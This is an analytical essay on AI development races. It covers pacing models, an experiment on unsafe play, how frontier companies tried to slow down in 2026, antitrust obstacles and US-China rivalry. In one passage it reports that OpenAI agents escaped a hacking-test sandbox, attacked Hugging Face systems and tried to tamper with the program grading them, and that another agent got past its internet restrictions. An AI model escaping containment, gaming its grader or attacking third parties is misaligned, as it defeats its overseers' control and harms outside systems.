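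The last column shows how long companies can race past the threshold before they will no longer stop. With *g* at 0.5, every year of racing above the threshold adds a year to the time safety needs to catch up. If the hazard is 0.08, the limit for two companies is 2.3 years, although they would have paced forever had they begun in time. Even at 0.12, the limit is less than four years. If an agreement is delayed, the companies can therefore lose their own reasons for keeping it.

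A company can lose little by trying to slow down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing when the rival catches up. The attempt is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing still shouldn't try it, but even a modest chance that the rival would also slow down could make it worthwhile.

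### What rivals can see

Pacing in this model depends on each company responding quickly to its rival's progress, which it can't do until it notices that progress. AI companies often use models internally that they have not released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a company has deployed. A company that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

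In the example with a hazard of 0.08, racing in secret is worth 12.5 − 4.8 exp(−0.08*L*), where *L* is the lag in years before the rival responds. With no lag this is 7.7, the value of a mutual race, and as the lag grows it approaches 12.5, the value of racing against a rival who never responds. Pacing remains an equilibrium until the secret race is worth more than 10, which happens at a lag of 8.2 years. The longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium falls to 2.1 years at a hazard of 0.06 and about ten weeks at 0.051. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short lag, while above the upper cutoff it remains an equilibrium however long the lag is.

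On these figures, secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. The figures don't show how long a lag companies could tolerate in practice, because the unit of time is arbitrary. If profits and danger changed as much in a month as they do here in a year, 2.1 years would become 2.1 months. In the model, a company's new capability also produces neither profit nor danger until it is deployed, so the model leaves out accidents with internal AI systems and any advantage a company might gain by using those systems in its own research.

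Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. One-shot models can give the opposite result. In one, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took the fewest risks when they knew nothing about capabilities. A team that chooses only once uses what it knows about its rival's strength to judge how much risk it must take to win. But when companies can keep adjusting their speed, each can respond to what it learns about its rival's conduct, and expecting that response deters the rival from speeding up.

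The two results are compatible. The effect of an inspector's report on the race depends on whether the companies can still respond to each other or one of them is about to make an irreversible choice.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh that uses a different model, found that transparency can have mixed effects even when companies do respond. In this model, each company advances at full speed until it stops permanently. Only advancing the frontier creates danger, so once both companies have stopped, they can keep earning safely from what they have built.

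If two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, both stop, but competition makes them stop later. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows steadily with capability. The companies would stop at a capability of 1.0 if they split the market evenly regardless of what they built. When the more capable company gets a larger share, the leader stops between 1.9 and 3.5. The upper limit is where a company would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop and that it could pull ahead by continuing.

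If one company stops first and its rival is slow to learn of it, the company falls behind while the rival continues to create danger for both. When the average delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both companies to race until disaster. A short enough delay rules out that equilibrium, although each company would still prefer to stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company suspects its rival of being a type that never stops, though each would stop immediately if it knew that the other would. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop will almost certainly do so. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and better monitoring can do harm. With faster detection, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping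 unconditionally, so a company that would have stopped at once now has a reason to wait. Stopping first makes sense again only if detection becomes faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave rivals worse off if they only partly trust each other and a stop is permanent.

### Races with a finishing line

A company also has to respond to its rival before the race is decided. The race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no end. Profits accrue continuously, and a company that responds at once loses nothing. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019; journal version 2020) study races that do end. Their model is evolutionary, so developers tend to imitate others who have done well rather than calculate an equilibrium.

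Developers compete in pairs over several rounds. They earn a small benefit in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast, but they lose everything with probability *p*. Monitors may also catch them in any round, in which case they earn nothing from that round. Conditional developers start safely and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round.

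In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe developers split the prize, while two unsafe developers split it *s* times as fast but each have probability *p* of losing their share. Safety is therefore better for everyone if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

For safety to spread by imitation, the risk must be much higher. Suppose half of a developer's possible rivals are safe and half unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much on average before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safety spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the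 two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all developers would do better if they were all safe, but imitation makes them unsafe.

Adding the conditional players does not change these limits. In a short race, the unsafe rival gains a one-round lead before they respond, which is enough to win the prize. In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize, so retaliation hurts the unsafe developer. With a setback risk of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of detection in each round, unsafe developers dominate short races, while safe and conditional ones dominate long races.

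Whether AI companies can restrain each other by threatening to respond to each other's moves therefore depends partly on whether the winner of the race would dominate, which the previous section discussed. A threat to respond later is a strong deterrent if companies will go on competing for customers for decades, but a weak one if a slight lead at one moment decides the outcome. A company that believes the race is nearly over will act as though it is, even if it is wrong.

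Han and colleagues find that adding teams to a short race widens the dilemma zone, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

Han and colleagues also find that in some long races, developers settle on safety even though the risk is so low that all would earn more by hurrying. Restraint would then slow AI more than the developers' own interests justify. But the study measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so we can infer little from this result about races that could harm other people.

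### How people play a race

All these results follow from assumptions about how rivals respond. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar race and recorded what they did.

Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

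The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had made the unsafe choice half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

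Over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, two players who always played safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, both players would do much better by always playing safe. But in every group, a single unsafe choice was tempting because it was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. Even in the riskiest group, it carried a risk of just 10 percent over nine rounds, and the expected payoff was about 99 units.

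Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the average shares of unsafe choices after the first round were almost the same, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. They also measured players' general attitude to risk with a choice among six gambles and expected it to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. The 10 percent group, which they added after seeing the first results, played unsafely significantly more often, at 64.0 percent.

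They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. For a player who had just played safe and was at an average position in the race, the odds of switching to unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, though this link was weaker.

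The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) in the full analysis, which accounted for first-round choices, and was not significant (*p* = 0.113) in the analysis that left them out. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Even the response to a rival's last move fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered.

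If people do copy their rivals, they can stay cautious or reckless depending on how they start. Fernández Domingos and Han included this in an evolutionary model by adding a strategy that Han and colleagues had left out, in which a player starts unsafe and then copies. When selection strongly favours successful strategies, constant unsafe play does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe-then-copy at 60 percent and safe-then-copy at 90 percent. But the version that best fits the experiment has weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy, so it explains the players' behaviour only loosely.

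These patterns came from exploratory analysis and need a new experiment to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depended on everything that happened earlier in the race, so the regressions do not show that one move caused the next. Because no group played without a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The players were anonymous members of the public with a few pounds at stake, whereas an AI company's managers answer to investors and colleagues and can call their competitors.

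The experiment differed most from the AI race in who bore the risk. After a setback, the reckless winner lost everything and the rival lost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ruins both companies, so each has reason to match its rival's restraint instead of exploiting it. The experiment did not test whether people facing that shared danger would hold back together.

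## Companies' attempts to slow down together in 2026

In 2026 the heads of AI companies faced a choice like the one Fernández Domingos and Han gave their players. Several said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and some slowed part of their work. These statements and slowdowns are the best evidence so far on whether competition prevents restraint among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A company can pause alone after an accident, promise to slow down if its rivals do, or sign an agreement with them, and competition affects each differently.

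### A weaker pledge and a staff statement

In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a commitment. But Anthropic had made the pledge alone and didn't need another company's agreement to withdraw it, so the case is little evidence of how long a promise between several companies would last.

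A promise to slow down only if rivals do the same is harder to interpret. A company that really wants mutual restraint, as in an assurance game, would make this promise, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company that means to race could also make it without having to slow down, if it expects at least one rival to refuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* takes the cynical view of an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival joined, calling it one "that never has to be kept". A sincere company should at least be working to get its rivals to join.

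In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but did not ask for a pause. They wanted this because the companies believed they were close to automating AI research, while every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

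The signatories know their companies from the inside, so their claim about competitive pressure deserves weight. But we can't tell from it how strong the pressure is, and pressure from rivals is a convenient excuse for not slowing down. The signatories disagreed about the remedy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

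### Pauses after accidents

Also in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the program grading them. The law firm Holland & Knight describes this as the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its model during a structured test. Anthropic also had milder incidents.

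OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work, as they reported in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. After another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

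| Company and month | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

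Competition evidently does not stop a company from halting work it has just found to be dangerous. But after an accident, a company that carries on risks another breach, lawsuits or hostile legislators whatever its rivals do, so it might pause even if it were certain that they would not. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run.

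### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

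He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

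Evaluators were also the easiest part for competing companies to accept, because a company can admit them without slowing the training of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that AI companies promote them as a safeguard that need not slow development. Evaluators are useful for pacing because they provide verification.

Three competitors endorsed the proposal within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay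 in launching Muse AI, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

Of these replies, only Altman's included a definite promise, which was about evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, delaying release makes pacing harder to sustain.

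The conditions for cooperation that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out in 2019 help explain why the companies largely agreed but committed to little. The September statements may have convinced each company that its rivals also feared a race, which would raise trust. But they did not reduce what a company would lose by slowing down alone or gain by breaking away. Outside evaluators could raise trust further, but changing those incentives would take penalties or a law that bound everyone.

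### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

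The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, give an internal team the power to check their controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

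Rivals signed this accord, so competition does not prevent every kind of joint agreement. But the accord sets no limit on the pace of development, so its signatories could keep all their promises and still race. That may be why Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after questioning the need for a slowdown. Each company can adopt the same controls without falling far behind the others, whereas a limit on pace would require them to give up what they are competing over.

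### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on evaluators in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

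Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for making the commitment but concludes that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised. Competition is part of the reason here too, because a company's most valuable secrets may be the information an evaluator needs to judge its risks.

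On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

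This delay is better evidence than the summer pauses, because no accident forced it. It suggests that a company can voluntarily give up several weeks, at least when it is doing well. But Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original schedule. Anthropic alone also decides when its safety work is good enough for the company to resume. The newsletter accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November.

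Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so we cannot tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

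Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as his own company does. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint, because Anthropic may lengthen its wait later and Amodei risks little by asking for a law that might never pass.

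The companies had not yet agreed on a joint limit on how fast they develop AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that by the beginning of December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Altman and Brockman had already proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models altogether.

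AI development had not slowed overall either. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI. The faster companies can progress, the more they give up by slowing down. With the previous section's invented figures, two companies prefer pacing together to racing together once the annual hazard exceeds 0.05. If full speed doubled while safety research stayed as it was, the hazard would have to exceed 0.15, because each company would give up three times as much profit growth by pacing. This threshold would rise less if AI sped up safety research as well.

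### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that wanted to do more together also had to comply with American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, so courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

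An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would train a more capable model before June, their subscribers would spend some months paying for weaker models than they would have had if the companies had kept competing. A court could treat that agreement as an output restriction whatever the companies' motives.

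The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Holland & Knight therefore doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement whose sole purpose was to restrict output. The firm expects a court to treat companies much more favourably if they invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

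The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection under antitrust law. It requires courts to judge them by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, anyone who sues successfully can recover only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' research outside the venture. Several companies could use it to run a common alignment laboratory, but probably not to promise one another that they would train their own models more slowly.

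Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not stop a company from pausing alone. It also would not apply to companies that slowed down because a statute required each of them to. Those who want a common pace therefore have a reason to seek legislation rather than an agreement.

### *Buist v. Anthropic* and the dispute over an exemption

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in San Francisco. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

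Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they also use the July staff statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object to competitors arranging this among themselves. The case was still undecided on 19 November, when Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) discussed it.

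To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and the events of September make that difficult. Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything, and he expected research to continue at its usual speed. The companies can reasonably answer that they never agreed to slow down. If that defence succeeds, it will also confirm how little they had achieved. Even a weak lawsuit may discourage cooperation, because executives have now seen plaintiffs use their public support for restraint as evidence against them.

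The companies' critics and supporters disagree about whether an exemption from competition law is necessary. Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for a waiver to begin. Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, who once led competition enforcement at the Justice Department, also think companies need no exemption to work together on safety.

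Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate safety work from limits on speed. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and the sharing of information about threats lawful under the rule of reason, but thinks the rule would be a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation. Altman can therefore be right that OpenAI may admit evaluators without an exemption, and Amodei can be right that a shared limit on speed might need one. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors how the law should treat companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities.

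The government showed little willingness to help. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out. The companies in the lawsuit were among those the President had brought together to sign the White House accord, but the accord gave its signatories no immunity. Even if a full exemption made an agreement lawful, competition would still give each company a reason to break it.

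### Would joint restraint protect the leading companies?

The administration's accusation reflects a common objection, that large companies want rules that will hold back smaller ones. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science and technology council, argues that the audits and assessments Amodei proposes are fixed costs, which a company with one large family of models can absorb but firms that build many small custom models cannot. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. He also does not want the industry to regulate itself.

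Legislators could address Sacks's point about costs by applying the rules only to frontier developers. Some safety advocates would resist this, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Amodei has also asked for things that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. In the passages thezvi quotes, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and Anthropic did so to some extent in November.

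A common speed limit could still favour whoever is ahead, even if newcomers pay nothing to comply. If every company may advance by the same amount each year, the leader keeps its lead. In the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader instead waits for its rival to catch up. Rules that restrict only the most capable models would come closer to that strategy and would be harder to dismiss as protection for incumbents. Companies are unlikely to adopt such rules themselves if the leader has to agree, so that objection is stronger against a private pact than against a law.

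Chinese state media made a similar complaint about the United States. *China Daily* compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing its guest list. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead, and he warned that if American companies slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. In September he hoped slowing down would gain an extra year or two for safety work, but in November he said the lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to twelve months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which American companies could not manage without an agreement with China.

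## Rivalry between states

An agreement with China would have to come from governments. Companies that want a common pace can ask Congress to impose one, but no higher authority can hold two states to their promises. The London policy institute Chatham House noted in March 2026 that the United Nations generally cannot override its members on technology.

### Fear and relative gains

Without an enforcer, each state protects itself, and its precautions can frighten the others. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this security dilemma in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Suppose one state builds weapons in case its neighbour turns hostile. The neighbour can't be sure what the weapons are for, so it builds some too, and the first state concludes it was right to worry. They can end up in an arms race even though neither wanted to attack.

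According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the difference is visible, a state can make itself safe without alarming others. The difference is hard to see with AI, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's software. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. If Fearon is right that AI would not give any state a reliable first strike against a nuclear power, the dilemma is milder than many governments fear.

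On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent also said China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own.

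A precaution on one side gives the other a reason to arm itself, much as Jervis described. The chip rules are partly defensive, but they are also meant to keep China behind, and a government that wants to stay ahead won't relax just because its rival proves peaceful. The rules also show that rivalry between states can slow AI on one side, which competition between companies rarely does.

States may also care about how much they gain compared with a rival (relative gains), not only about how much they gain themselves (absolute gains). In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco expressed a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state cares about the gap between them.

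In the assurance game from the first section, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side and going fast alone was worth 2.5, so each held back if it trusted the other. The state left behind got 1. If states also value the gap of 1.5, going fast alone is worth 2.5 + 1.5*k*, which exceeds 3 once *k* is above one third. With *k* at one half, the game becomes this:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
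| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0.25, 3.25 |
| **A goes fast** | 3.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. AI is as dangerous as before, and both sides still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but trust is no longer enough to keep them from racing.

Companies also care about relative position, but a company that falls behind can usually merge, change its business or go bankrupt without being invaded. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about relative gains mainly when a rival could turn its gains into military force. Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that the worry also weakens as more states take part, because a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival loses ground to all the others. AI has only two leading powers, which on Snidal's reasoning is the worst case for cooperation.

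### The case that no acceptable terms exist

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, a policy essay written before the 2026 talks, argues that governments are very unlikely to agree on AI before a crisis, because neither leading power has reason to accept terms that the other could also accept. His argument has six premises:

1. No agreement can work without the United States, where companies build most frontier models and which controls much of the supply of chips.
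2. The United States can regulate its own companies through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It may want factories, military bases or intelligence from them, but it is unwilling to concede much in return.
3. China can't lead instead. Washington would refuse to join, and other countries would fear losing American chips and models if they did.
4. An enforceable agreement requires verification, which could expose model weights, training methods or, in China's case, smuggled chips. Both powers guard these closely.
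5. Other countries cannot bring the two together, because they have little leverage and know less about AI than the governments they would want to restrain.
6. Governments disagree about how much AI matters, and they will change their minds while they negotiate.

Chatham House reaches the same conclusion and adds that developing countries mostly want access to AI rather than limits on it. Its reasoning follows Leicht's so closely that it is little independent support.

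The second premise is the weakest. American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and if one of them lost control of a powerful model, the United States would suffer too. Washington would also need Beijing's cooperation for any slowdown longer than the American lead. So the premise describes a government that doesn't want to slow down, and if that government changed its mind, it would have a strong reason to negotiate.

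How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it limits. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre without seeing a model's weights. Leicht accepts that verification technology has improved but doubts that two suspicious governments would trust it.

But American officials have said things that support his main claim. In May 2026, Bessent said that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and that the United States would write its own practices and values into the rules before spreading them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If the leading country negotiates in order to set the terms, the follower has a reason to wait until it has caught up. The terms are also hard to balance. Freezing both countries' models at today's level would keep China behind,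 while a common ceiling above that level would let it catch up.

Leicht doesn't think such interests are permanent. He points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the major powers. Earlier appeals to reason had failed, but by then Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

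In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman take the opposing view. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, the race to build it is likely to ruin whoever enters, for three reasons.

A race between states to build transformative AI creates three dangers. The first is war, because a state that expects its rival to gain such power soon has a strong reason to attack first. The second is loss of control. A system strong enough to defeat a great power may also be too strong for its makers to control, and haste leaves them less time to find out. The third is domestic. Whoever controlled the system would hold enormous power over their own country, so the United States could lose the liberal democracy it was racing to protect.

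Their argument holds up well even if states care about relative gains, because a state can gain less by getting ahead when the shared danger is greater. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, while racing alone is worth 2 to the racer and 0 to its rival. By Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 2 + 2*k*, so it beats restraint only if *k* is above 4. In the milder assurance game above, a *k* of one third was enough.

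But Katzke and Futerman's argument will only persuade a government that believes in both the prize and the danger. A government that expects AI to bring only ordinary economic and military advantages has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, and may see no need for a treaty. On 20 November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) At the same press conference he worried that the technology "may be too super", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He appears to accept both parts of the argument, at least in passing, without drawing its conclusion.

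### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. If leaders describe AI as something that one country will win, they encourage their own side to treat safety as a delay and make it harder to discuss the technology openly. They also give rival countries a reason to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended that governments describe AI as a shared priority for the global good.

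In the assurance game, race rhetoric lowers *q*, the probability each side gives to the other's restraint. It may also raise *k*, by leading the public to judge success by the gap with a rival. Once leaders have promised to win, a pause looks like surrender. In September Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and in November Bessent said the country had to stay ahead.

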